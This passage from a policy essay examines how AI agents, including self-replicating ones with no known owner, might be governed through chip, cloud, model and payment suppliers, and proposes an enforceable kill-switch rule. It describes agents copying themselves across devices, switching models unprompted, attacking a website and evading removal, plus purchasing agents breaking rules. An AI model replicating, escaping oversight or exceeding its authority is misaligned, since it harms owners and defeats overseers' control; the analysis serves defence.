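Hu and Rong propose regulating the people who build the underlying systems, such as blockchain developers and the makers of sealed processors. Rules built into those systems could apply to agents with no known owner. One draft standard would require agents to appear in a shared identity register before they could build a reputation or be found by others. Another would withhold payment until an evaluator confirmed that the agent had done the job.

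Both standards bind only agents that use them, and an agent could move to a network with looser rules. The builders of these systems are far fewer than the agents and so easier to regulate, but they would also gain considerable power without having been elected.

### What still reaches an independent agent

An agent with no lawful supplier still needs machines, network connections and something to spend its money on, and several groups can make those harder to get.

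| Who could act | What they could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Device makers and retailers | Sell devices without default passwords and keep them updated | Millions of old and unbranded devices are already in homes |
| Internet providers | Warn or disconnect customers whose devices send unusual traffic | Traffic between data centres looks much more like normal business |
| Stablecoin issuers | Freeze money at a known address | The agent can switch to a currency with no issuer |
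| Currency exchanges | Refuse to convert suspicious funds | The agent may never need ordinary money |
| Model developers | Test for replication before publishing the weights | They can't recall a model once people have copied it |

Defenders don't have to remove every copy. Let c be the number of successful copies each agent makes per day, and L the average number of days before somebody removes it. The number of agents falls over time if

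c × L < 1

Suppose each agent makes one copy every five days, so c is 0.2, and survives 30 days. It leaves six successors on average, and the population grows quickly. If better-protected devices halve the copying rate to 0.1 and internet providers cut average survival to nine days, each agent leaves 0.9 successors and the population shrinks, though neither measure would be enough alone.

Slow replicators on household devices may be among the easier to detect. At half a byte per parameter, a model with 26 billion parameters takes up 13 gigabytes, and a model split across several devices has to exchange data constantly. According to Tom's Hardware, this traffic would be very easy to detect. It is odd for a TV box to upload gigabytes overnight, but its owner is unlikely to notice, so an internet provider would have to look for such uploads and have a reason to act.

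Powerful servers are harder to protect by this method, because large model transfers are routine in data centres. In tests by Air and colleagues, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median detection time of 10 days for companies. An agent that made one copy an hour could make 240 in that time. Automatic blocking would therefore be far more useful on these servers than a team of investigators.

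Some agents are easier to stop because they don't carry their own model. *personality self replicators* describes agents defined by text files of about 50 kilobytes, which are easy to copy. If such an agent relies on a hosted model, the model's developer can cut it off. This may work only once, because an agent that could reliably change its own model would move to another supplier or to an open-weight model. The testing company Irregular has seen an agent change its model without instructions, according to Collins (2026), in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*.

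As with other dangers of open-weight models, the strongest control in the table is the developer's decision before release. But leading companies have reduced the role of replication tests in their safety policies. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic once treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards but dropped that trigger in 2026, and that OpenAI moved replication to a research category that no longer delays releases.

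Testing whether a model can copy itself matters less for hosted models, whose weights stay on company servers unless somebody steals them. It would make more sense to require the tests from developers of open-weight models. All the models that copied themselves in tests by Air and colleagues were open-weight. Some refused at first, but refusals give little protection once the weights are public.

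Anthropic's researchers advise making systems harder to infect but also preparing for a world where replicators "are here to stay", according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*. Governments already handle ordinary botnets this way. They dismantle some, protect important systems from the rest and accept that many devices will stay infected.

### Leverage at the highest level of agency

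The case for leverage points is that an agent may ignore a stated rule but can't run without a computer. This argument gets weaker at the highest level of agency, where the skills that make an agent hard to govern by rules also make it hard to govern through suppliers. An agent that is very good at getting its own resources can replace a supplier that refuses it.

Escaping suppliers is harder than breaking a rule, though. The purchasing agents in the earlier tests broke a rule by choosing a cheaper vendor. To escape its suppliers, an agent has to obtain a model, break into or rent machines, find money and avoid removal, and one failure can end the attempt. Many agents will therefore be able to break rules long before they can survive without lawful suppliers. Leverage points are most useful against those agents, which probably include nearly all the agents that businesses use today.

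Nobody knows how long this gap will last. It will narrow as small models improve, and a criminal can narrow it further by supplying whatever the agent can't get for itself. Even then, lawful suppliers would keep some influence. An agent confined to stolen televisions would run far more slowly than a bank's security software in a data centre, and it would probably have to use a weaker model. This gives defenders an advantage, but it protects a bank much better than it protects a small importer with no security staff.

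Suppliers also have to act in time. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face depended on OpenAI's models, so the company could have switched them off. But IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI detected unusual activity only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. If the agents had set up independent copies by then, switching off the originals would not have stopped the copies. For the most capable agents, the useful controls are therefore the early ones: secure test environments, checks before releasing weights, and monitoring that can stop an agent before it has anywhere else to run.

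## Misuse of leverage points and legal limits on them

The best argument against governing through suppliers is that a supplier that can stop a dangerous agent within minutes can stop a newspaper or a political campaign just as quickly. A court has to hear the importer before it fines her, but her bank can usually close her account under its own terms without showing her any evidence, and she may have nobody to appeal to. A government that couldn't lawfully punish her might be tempted to ask the bank to do it instead. This is easier when the market is concentrated, because officials have fewer companies to persuade.

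### Three disputes over payments

In late November 2010 WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, began releasing American diplomatic cables. Within weeks PayPal, Mastercard, Visa and Bank of America had stopped handling donations to it. No court had found that WikiLeaks had broken the law, but PayPal pointed to a State Department letter that described the site's activities as illegal. In January 2011 the US Treasury said it lacked the evidence to put WikiLeaks on its sanctions list. The companies had already done much of what sanctions would have done, without the evidence needed to impose them.

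WikiLeaks claimed that the blockade cut its revenue by 95%. DataCell, which collected donations for WikiLeaks, sued Visa's partner in Iceland. It won in the country's Supreme Court in April 2013, more than two years after the blockade began. A small organisation without savings would probably have closed by then.

In 2013, the US Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks that earned fees by processing payments for fraudulent merchants. One of them, Four Oaks Bank, paid $1.2 million to settle. But the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many banks, had published a list of "high-risk" merchants that included both Ponzi schemes and lawful businesses such as ammunition dealers. Critics accused officials of using the banks to drive out trades they disliked. The FDIC's inspector general later found no evidence that the agency had used the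 list to target banks. Even without a deliberate campaign, lawful merchants could lose their accounts, because a bank that earns $2,000 a year from a gun shop has little reason to risk a subpoena over it. The FDIC withdrew the list in 2014, and the Justice Department ended the operation in 2017.

In August 2025 President Trump signed an order against what it called politicized debanking. It directed regulators to stop criticising banks for "reputation risk", and to find and penalise banks that had turned customers away over their politics, religion or lawful business. The order addresses a real danger, but it also gives officials a new way to press banks to keep customers whom the government favours. It also makes a statute more important for AI rules, because a bank that refuses AI agents with no responsible person is in a much stronger legal position if the law forbids such agents than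 if the bank merely thinks them risky.

The US Constitution sets some limits on informal pressure by officials. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech for the government. The National Rifle Association had accused Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, of pressing insurers and banks to drop it. An appeals court later dismissed the claim against her because the law had not been clear enough at the time to make her personally liable. Victims of such pressure may therefore recover nothing even if a court recognizes their right.

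### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In 2026 the US government used its leverage to try to make Anthropic remove safety limits. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

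On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The two threats rested on conflicting views of the company, as a danger to national security and as an essential supplier.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon and Google sell cloud services to both the military and Anthropic, so Anthropic could have lost its servers if they had taken the announcement literally. Formal designations followed in early March under two procurement laws. Anthropic had to challenge them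 in separate courts, which reached opposite results.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a chance to respond, and exceeded its authority under the first of the two laws. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity.

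The government's whole justification was a four-page memo dated one business day after Hegseth announced his decision. The department's rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but the official negotiating the contract with Anthropic wrote the memo. The official warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that the company can't access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, so giving Anthropic a chance to reply would have exposed the mistake. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, the same official emailed Anthropic about the contract, saying "I think we are very close here".

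In April the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the designation made under the second law. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that the department could reasonably fear a version that refused authorised tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges saying that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor that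 enforces its restrictions openly.

Developers do train models to refuse some tasks, and a later version could refuse more, so the majority had a point. But the department tests each version before deploying it and can buy from another supplier. The court's treatment of procedure is harder to defend. According to Anthropic's rehearing petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority excused the procedural shortfalls because hearing from the company first would not have changed Hegseth's decision. That reasoning gives companies the least protection when officials have already made up their minds.

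The September ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but it does not bar Claude from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive.

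The government's lawyers have defended a much narrower ban than Hegseth announced. They told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. By then several law firms had suggested that contractors reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. A broad public threat can therefore do damage even if nobody enforces it. Anthropic could afford to fight in two courts, but a start-up with one large government customer would probably have dropped its restrictions.

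### Presidential regulation

Both the supply-chain designation and the Fable 5 order relied on national-security powers rather than a law about AI. *Presidential Regulation* (Meyer and Sitaraman 2025) describes this as a wider pattern of presidents using foreign-affairs, national-security and emergency powers to regulate the American economy. Congress is deadlocked and courts often strike down ambitious rules from ordinary agencies, but judges defer heavily to the president on foreign affairs. Since foreign and domestic matters overlap, a domestic rule is more likely to survive in court if the president treats it as a security measure.

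Meyer and Sitaraman argue that the results are less transparent, less accountable and less stable than legislation or ordinary agency rules. An agency making an ordinary rule publishes a draft, takes comments and explains its choice. A letter to one company involves none of these steps, and a later letter can reverse it. *The What, When, How, and Why of Presidential Regulation* (Murphy, 2025) quotes their warning that presidents can also choose "which domestic constituencies to favor". A company's treatment may then depend on its relations with the White House.

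Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, apply the criticism to the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026, which officials lifted within weeks through informal negotiations. They want Congress to pass a statute and create an expert agency. A defender of presidential action could reply that Congress may take years, while a dangerous model could cause harm next week. That justifies emergency powers with a short time limit, but not their indefinite use in place of a law.

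### Weaponized interdependence

Governments can also use leverage points against other countries. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman called this "weaponized interdependence" in 2019. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining the network that everyone else uses. A state with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or deny its rivals access, which they call the chokepoint effect.

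Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgium-based service that carries payment messages between banks. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States used SWIFT's data to trace terrorist financing. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. American AI policy also uses both effects. Customer checks at data centres provide information, and chip controls deny access.

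Every use of a chokepoint gives customers a reason to find a substitute. Suppose a cut-off would cost a foreign data centre operator $100 million, and avoiding American chips would add $5 million a year to its costs. If the operator estimates the chance of a cut-off at 2% a year, its expected annual loss is $2 million, which is less than the cost of switching, so it keeps buying American chips. If sanctions on a neighbouring country raise that estimate to 10%, the expected loss rises to $10 million a year and the operator switches. It may not return to American chips when relations improve, because by then it will have paid for new equipment and retrained its engineers.

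Russia followed roughly this course. After sanctions disrupted some of its card payments in 2014, it built a national system to process domestic ones. When Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian operations in 2022, their cards kept working inside the country. But INSTEX, which European governments set up in 2019 to support trade with Iran despite American sanctions, completed only one transaction before they closed it in 2023. Building substitutes takes money and persistence, and China has plenty of both. The United States would probably keep its leverage over chips for longer if it reserved cut-offs for serious threats and told buyers clearly what would trigger one.

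### Large firms and the resilience alternative

Because concentration makes enforcement easier, regulators may become too willing to accept it. Compliance costs also favour large firms. If customer checks cost every provider at least $5 million a year, that is trivial for a company with $100 billion in revenue but at least a quarter of revenue for one with $20 million. *Mapping AI Policy* also describes the opposite problem, that encouraging open-weight models could spread power more widely but would make it harder to enforce rules and limit what malicious users can do.

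Exempting small suppliers reduces the burden on them, but rule-breakers will switch to the exempt suppliers. A shared public checking service might work better, since a small provider could use it without building its own. Neither measure would do much to reduce market concentration that has other causes, such as the cost of a chip factory.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose focusing on making society resilient to misuse instead of restricting who can have powerful AI. Restrictions must work almost everywhere to be effective, and they concentrate power in the companies that still have it. Resilience means that banks detect fraud better, software companies repair flaws faster, and hospitals can keep working during an attack. These defences help whether the attacker uses a hosted model, a stolen one or no AI at all.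 They are also harder to turn against a critic of the government than a power to cut off supplies is.

Resilience is a better response than restricting supply to dangers that open-weight models have already made common, but it is weaker against harms that a society can't absorb, such as an engineered pandemic. Restricting supply can give a society time to build defences, so the two policies are less opposed than their supporters sometimes suggest.

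Protecting customers and enforcing rules conflict over how easily customers can switch suppliers. In October 2022 a British court ordered the liquidation of UKCloud, a cloud provider used by public bodies. The government provided £20 million in working capital, and by February 2023 the customers had moved elsewhere, reportedly without unexpected disruption to public services, according to Internet Policy Review's *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?*. European law now requires cloud providers to help customers switch. This protects a hospital whose supplier fails or suddenly cuts it off, but it also helps a rule-breaker leave before a provider finishes investigating.

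### Two kinds of error

Even an honest gatekeeper will refuse innocent customers. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a payment company's million customers breaks a rule, and the company's automatic check catches 95% of the rule-breakers but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-breakers | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Other customers | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
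| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flagged customers, or about 9%, have broken the rule, even though the check sounds accurate. Closing every flagged account would punish more than ten innocent customers for each guilty one and still miss 50 rule-breakers.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what the company does to the people it flags. Let H be the harm prevented by stopping one rule-breaker, and W the harm done to one innocent customer. Acting on every flag does more good than harm only if

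950 × H > 9,990 × W

so H must be at least 10.5 times W. A ten-minute delay to a payment does so little harm that it will often pass this test. Closing a shop's only bank account could bankrupt it, so the company would need much stronger evidence.

A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Suppose trained staff review all 10,940 cases, and they also catch 95% of rule-breakers and wrongly confirm 1% of the others. They would confirm about 903 rule-breakers and 100 innocent customers, so about 90% of the refusals would be correct. At half an hour a case, the review would take 5,470 hours, or about 137 working weeks for one person. Staff who trust the software too much will repeat its mistakes, so their review will improve accuracy very little.

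### Safeguards and their cost in speed

Nine safeguards would make misuse harder. Most of them add little delay to an urgent refusal, and the times below are rough.

| Safeguard | What it requires | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory basis | A law defines the breach and authorises the refusal | Months or years to pass the law, then almost none |
| Named decision-maker | One person signs the decision and answers for it | Minutes if somebody is always on duty |
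| Evidence | The decision-maker records the facts before acting | Hours for a simple case, weeks for a hidden owner |
| Notice | The customer sees the accusation and can reply | Days, which a rule-breaker can use to move money |
| Narrow scope | The refusal covers one agent or service where possible | Little if each agent has its own credentials |
| Graduated steps | A warning, limit or pause comes before closure | Days if each step waits for a reply, none for an immediate pause |
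| Appeal | Somebody independent can reverse the decision | None if the refusal stays in force meanwhile |
| Expiry | The refusal ends unless somebody justifies renewing it | None at first, then regular reviews |
| Published counts | Suppliers report refusals, reversals and government requests | None |

Evidence and notice requirements cause most of the delay in an individual case. A law could allow a pause of up to 72 hours on limited evidence and require the full procedure for anything longer. If the pause expired automatically, a slow official could not keep an innocent customer waiting past the deadline.

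American courts already draw a similar distinction. They have allowed the government to freeze a suspected terrorist group's assets first and hear objections later, because the money could otherwise disappear. In August 2026, in a case brought by the Chinese company Hesai, the appeals court in Washington required more when the government has shown no need for urgency. The government must then give notice, disclose its unclassified evidence and allow a written reply before it labels an organisation a security risk, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained in Anthropic's case. Stopping an agent that is emptying a bank account is much more like freezing the suspected terrorist group's assets than like acting in a contract dispute.

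These constitutional protections apply mainly to governments, so a legislature would have to impose equivalent duties on private gatekeepers. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to explain their removals, hear complaints and publish figures. Penalties should also cover turning away honest customers, because a bank fined only for serving rule-breakers will refuse anyone who looks doubtful. Published counts of refusals and reversals would help expose this. If appeals reversed 60% of a bank's refusals, its regulator would know that the checks needed work. A low reversal rate would be less informative, because many wrongly refused customers never appeal.

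Written safeguards are themselves stated rules, and officials can ignore them. The first law used against Anthropic already required Hegseth to determine that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, and to tell Congress which ones he had considered. He signed a statement that none were available and sent six identical notices that discussed no alternatives. Anthropic got a remedy under that law only because it could afford to sue and a judge read the record closely.

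## Making one rule enforceable: a worked example

Parliament's rule for the importer required any AI agent that moves money to have a responsible person and to stop when that person withdraws authority. A judge would struggle to enforce this as written. It is unclear how the responsible person withdraws authority or whom they must tell. "Stop" could mean only making no new payments, or also cancelling payments already on their way. The duty to stop falls only on the agent, which nobody can usefully fine.

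### Models from finance

Stock markets have dealt with runaway software for years. In Britain, *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems* requires investment firms to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, and to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. The European Union has the same requirement, and ESMA (2017), its markets regulator, calls an effective kill function essential because algorithms do not always behave as expected. The FCA's *Article 18 Prevention of disorderly trading conditions* requires exchanges to be able to limit how many orders a member sends per second, and to suspend a trader's access on their own initiative or at the request of the member or the regulator.

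Knight Capital's trading loss in August 2012 shows why automated systems need limits as well as a clearly responsible party. Faulty software at the American trading firm sent four million unintended orders to the market in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million, according to City AM's *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake*. The firm was clearly responsible and had every reason to prevent the error, but it had no adequate control to block orders above a set threshold. It later paid $12 million, less than 3% of its loss, to settle charges brought by the SEC (2013), the US markets regulator.

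American consumer law sensibly makes the bank the one to tell. If a customer gives someone her card and that person spends more than she allowed, she is fully liable until she notifies her bank that the person no longer has permission, according to *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator. She therefore has a reason to report trouble quickly, and the bank has a reason to act once she does. The importer could not rely on this law, because it covers only personal accounts. It also defines a "person" as a human or an organisation, so it is unclear whether it applies to an AI agent.

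### The rewritten rule

Parliament could combine these ideas in seven clauses. The deadlines are illustrative.

1. Before a payment company lets an AI agent pay anyone, it must verify a responsible person, give the agent its own credential and set a daily spending limit.
2. The responsible person withdraws authority by notifying the payment company, which must accept notices at any hour and record the time.
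3. Within one minute, the payment company must refuse new payments from the agent, and from any other agent using its authority, and try to cancel unfinished ones.
4. It must also alert the companies that supply the agent's server and model, which must suspend the agent within 15 minutes.
5. Within an hour, it must tell the responsible person which payments it stopped, which went through and which it cannot account for.
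6. The responsible person bears losses up to the one-minute deadline, and the payment company bears later ones unless the responsible person was party to a fraud.
7. If nobody can find a responsible person, a regulator may give the notice instead.

A breach is now easy to prove from the bank's own records, which might show that it recorded the importer's notice at 10:00 and sent a payment for the agent at 10:03. The bank must act whether or not the agent obeys. A separate credential also lets the importer stop the agent without closing her account, an ability that *Delegation Rights* (2026) describes as essential to any system of delegation.

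The daily limit has to cover all her agents together. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of two purchasing agents jointly assigned to buy one item. Each buys one, as its own limit allows, so the owner ends up with two. Similarly, five agents with separate daily limits of $2,000 could spend $10,000 in a day. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes one remedy, a shared ledger that sets aside the money for each payment before the agent can make it.

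Clause 5 is necessary because an agent can appear to have stopped when it hasn't. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a controller who cancels a task, revokes the agent's credential and watches the program close, but another company's server has already accepted an instruction from the agent and can still carry it out. In the paper's small software tests, an action scheduled earlier went through in both runs that only cancelled the task, and in one that only withdrew authority at the source. It failed in both runs that also put a barrier at the service carrying out the action. Zhu and Wang would allow "cannot tell" as an official answer, so that nobody treats silence as proof that the revocation worked.

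A payment company might also miss the notice because of a network fault. *Mandato* (2026) proposes that a checkpoint refuse every action when its information about withdrawn authority is older than a set limit. With a limit of one minute, the agent could not keep spending for hours during a fault, but agents that still had authority would be stopped too.

### Scoring the leverage points

The table scores the rewritten rule on the six tests from the first section, where 2 is good, 1 is partial and 0 is poor. The scores are judgements, and a different rule would score differently.

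| Test | Chips | Cloud | Hosted models | Payments | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need | 1: the agent needs chips, but not new ones | 2: it cannot run without a computer | 2: it cannot choose actions without a model | 2: it cannot move money without a way to pay | 1: a company account requires it, a personal one does not |
| Concentration | 2: a few designers and factories | 1: three large providers and many small ones | 1: a few leading developers, but many resellers | 1: a few card networks, but thousands of banks | 1: one registrar per jurisdiction, but many jurisdictions |
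| Visibility of breaches | 0: chipmakers see no payments | 0: providers see activity, but not what it pays for | 1: developers may see a payment instruction, but not the withdrawal | 2: the bank records both the notice and the payment | 0: registrars see no payments |
| Ability to refuse | 0: chipmakers cannot recall old chips | 2: providers can suspend an account in minutes | 2: developers can cancel a key in minutes | 2: the bank can decline the next payment | 0: striking off is slow and leaves the agent running |
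| Lack of substitutes | 0: older or rented chips will do | 1: the agent can move, with some delay | 0: software can switch models at once | 1: stablecoins work, but many suppliers refuse them | 0: the owner can use a foreign company |
| Precision | 0: limits affect every chip buyer | 1: suspension may stop the owner's other software | 1: many customers may share one key | 2: the bank can cancel one agent's credential | 0: the whole company loses its legal status |
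| Total out of 12 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 10 | 2 |

Payments score well above the other options, so the rewritten rule gives payment companies the main duty. All zeros count the same in the totals, though some are much easier to fix than others. A cloud provider can't see that a payment breaks the rule, but the bank can tell it which agent to suspend, whereas there is no similar fix for the chipmakers' zeros. Registration's total also understates its usefulness, because banks use company registers to help find the responsible person.

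### Warnings first, or suspension first?

In 1992 Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that regulators enforce rules in steps. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* describes their model as a pyramid, with persuasion at the broad base and coercion as the last resort. A regulator begins by appealing to people's sense of responsibility and becomes tougher only with those who don't respond.

This suits the first half of the importer's rule. Suppose the responsible person named on her account has left the company. The bank could write to her and give her seven days to name someone else. If she ignored the letter, it could cut the agent's daily limit from $2,000 to $200, suspend the agent after two weeks and cancel its credential after a month. Most owners would probably answer the letter, so the bank would rarely need the later steps.

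Gradual escalation works poorly for the second half. Once the importer has withdrawn authority, two days of warnings and reduced limits would give the agent two more days to spend her money. The bank should suspend the agent immediately and investigate afterwards, since it can easily lift a mistaken suspension. Gradual escalation still suits the bank's own breaches. A bank that misses the one-minute deadline once might get a letter, and one that misses it every month might face fines and then a ban on serving new agents.

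Braithwaite's page *responsive regulation* lists several studies as evidence that the approach works, though he is not a neutral judge of it. The approach also does little to help a regulator find breaches. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, ask what theories of this kind offer regulators who lack a good detection strategy and deploy their inspectors inflexibly. The three cases that follow differ mainly in detection. Their times are targets or rough guesses, not measurements.

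### Case 1: a registered company on a large cloud

The importer's agent has its own credential, a $2,000 daily limit, a server from a large cloud provider and a hosted model. The bank acts first.

1. At 9:50 the bank warns her that the agent has paid a new supplier. The spending limit is already in force.
2. At 10:00 she withdraws the agent's authority in her banking app.
3. By 10:01 the bank refuses new payments and starts trying to cancel unfinished ones.
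4. By 10:15 the cloud provider and the model's developer have suspended the agent, in case it had saved another card number.
5. By 11:00 the bank has told her what it stopped and what it couldn't.
6. The next day, she either restores the agent with a lower limit or cuts it off permanently.

If the limit holds, the agent can spend no more than $2,000 that day, but she may still owe money for goods. Blycha and colleagues explain that, under the common law, a principal who has presented an agent as authorised remains bound to people who deal with it in good faith and haven't heard otherwise. If the agent ordered 500 boxes from a regular supplier at 10:05, the supplier might be able to insist on payment. She should therefore notify her suppliers as well as her bank.

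Some owners can't safely stop every payment. A hospital might let its agent keep paying approved drug suppliers and block all other payments. Blycha and colleagues suggest narrowing an agent's authority like this when a full stop would cause serious loss. This approach is sensible if the fault affects one kind of payment, but risky if somebody has hijacked the agent.

The clearest sign of failure would be a payment sent after 10:01. A charge to her other card would show that the agent could bypass the bank's controls. A regulator could also test banks by withdrawing authority from 100 test agents. It should publish the slowest times as well as the average, because customers whose agents take longest to stop lose the most. If 95 agents stopped within a minute and five took an hour, the average of about four minutes would obscure the five long delays.

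### Case 2: a foreign shell company, a reseller and stablecoins

A shell company registered abroad runs an agent that sells goods to small businesses, takes payment in stablecoins and never delivers. The agent runs on a server rented through a reseller, and nobody has verified a responsible person. The victims know the address they paid, so the stablecoin's issuer can act first by freezing the tokens there. A regulator would give the notice under clause 7.

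Nobody should warn the shell company before the freeze, because it would use the time to move the money. The issuer can freeze the tokens only after somebody connects the address to the fraud, so freezing them within a day would be a good result. If the agent takes $10,000 a day and passes it on immediately, a freeze that takes ten days will miss about $100,000.

Spending limits built into the agent's wallet would offer little protection, even if the shell company had set them honestly. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent payments on blockchains, points out that the wallet checks each payment against such limits when the agent submits it. The agent can therefore exceed what the owner intended by repeating, splitting or timing payments that are each acceptable.

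Gradual measures make more sense against the reseller, because it has a business to lose. The cloud provider could give it 24 hours to identify the customer and suspend the agent. If the reseller refused, the provider could stop it from adding customers, then suspend the servers involved, and finally end its contract. Ending the contract would also disconnect honest customers, so the provider should give them time to move. Stopping the server might take two to five days, but finding the shell company's owner could take months, and investigators may never manage it.

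The share of victims' losses that the issuer freezes is a useful measure of success. If victims lost $60,000 and the issuer froze $3,000, the plan is failing even if every company met its deadline. It is also failing if the same agent reappears through another reseller the next week, as the spam pharmacies did when they changed banks.

### Case 3: no known owner

The last agent may be a stolen copy, or it may still be running after the company that launched it has closed. It holds its own cryptocurrency key and runs on other people's computers. The agent is in breach from the start because it has no responsible person, and nobody can withdraw its authority. A regulator can still give notice under clause 7, but there is no payment company to receive it.

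The businesses that deal with the agent will therefore act first. Banks can refuse to send money to its known addresses, and stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens held there. Government offices could turn it away if they adopted the design by Blycha and colleagues, which blocks any agent without a valid credential, including one whose company has dissolved.

There is nobody to warn, but banks could impose a spending limit of sorts by delaying large transfers to unfamiliar cryptocurrency addresses for a day, though this would cause honest customers some inconvenience. Suspension means freezing the agent's funds and disconnecting the machines that investigators have found, and cut-off means removing every copy of the agent. The owner of an infected server should save its records before wiping it, if that takes only a few minutes. Arbel and colleagues imagine an investigation into a home network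 in which several of the AI agents involved disappeared months ago and no company recognises another. Without records, the investigators in that story have little evidence.

Defenders might clear the first machine within hours, but clearing all of them could take weeks or prove impossible. The number of copies removed is misleading by itself, because if defenders remove 200 a week while 250 new ones appear, the total still grows. Parliament should not expect the importer's rule to do much here beyond making the agent poorer and easier to notice.

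### Combining payment and cloud checks

An agent that moves money needs both a way to pay and a computer, so a violator has to get past the checks on both. Suppose payment checks stop 60% of violators and cloud checks stop 50%. These figures are purely illustrative. Of every 100 violators, 40 evade the payment checks and 50 evade the cloud checks. If the failures are independent, half of those 40 also evade the cloud checks:

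0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2

So 20% escape both checks. But if the 50 who evade the cloud checks include all 40 who evade the payment checks, 40% escape, because the cloud checks catch nobody whom the payment checks missed.

The second result is more likely to be close to the truth, because the same trick often defeats both checks. A shell company with a paid nominee as its director can show a bank and a cloud provider the same papers, and both may consult the same company register. Violators also differ in how careful they are and whether they can afford a good forger, so those who pass one check are more likely to pass the other. If 80% of those who evade the payment checks also evade the cloud checks, 32% of all violators evade both.

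A second check is therefore most useful if it relies on different evidence. Suppose the cloud provider inspects the same papers more carefully and raises its success rate from 50% to 60%. If the 40 violators it still misses are the same 40 who evade the payment checks, the number who escape does not change. Test purchases that trace where the money goes might catch a quarter of those 40, leaving 30. A regulator could estimate this overlap by having testers present one set of false company papers to both a bank and a cloud provider.

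### A checklist for any AI rule

Someone assessing a proposed AI rule can ask the same questions that shaped the importer's rule. If a proposal fails the first two, compliance will depend mostly on goodwill. New York's law on hiring software failed the first because outsiders could not tell when someone had broken it.

- What event counts as a breach, and what record would prove it?
- Who sees that record first, and do they have a duty to act?
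- What could they withhold that the system needs at that moment?
- How long may they take, and how much harm could the system do in that time?
- Where would a rule-breaker go next, and would the same trick defeat the other checks?
- Who can act if nobody can find a responsible person?
- Who pays if a gatekeeper acts too late, and how can an innocent customer get a refusal reversed?
- What published figure would show that the rule is failing?
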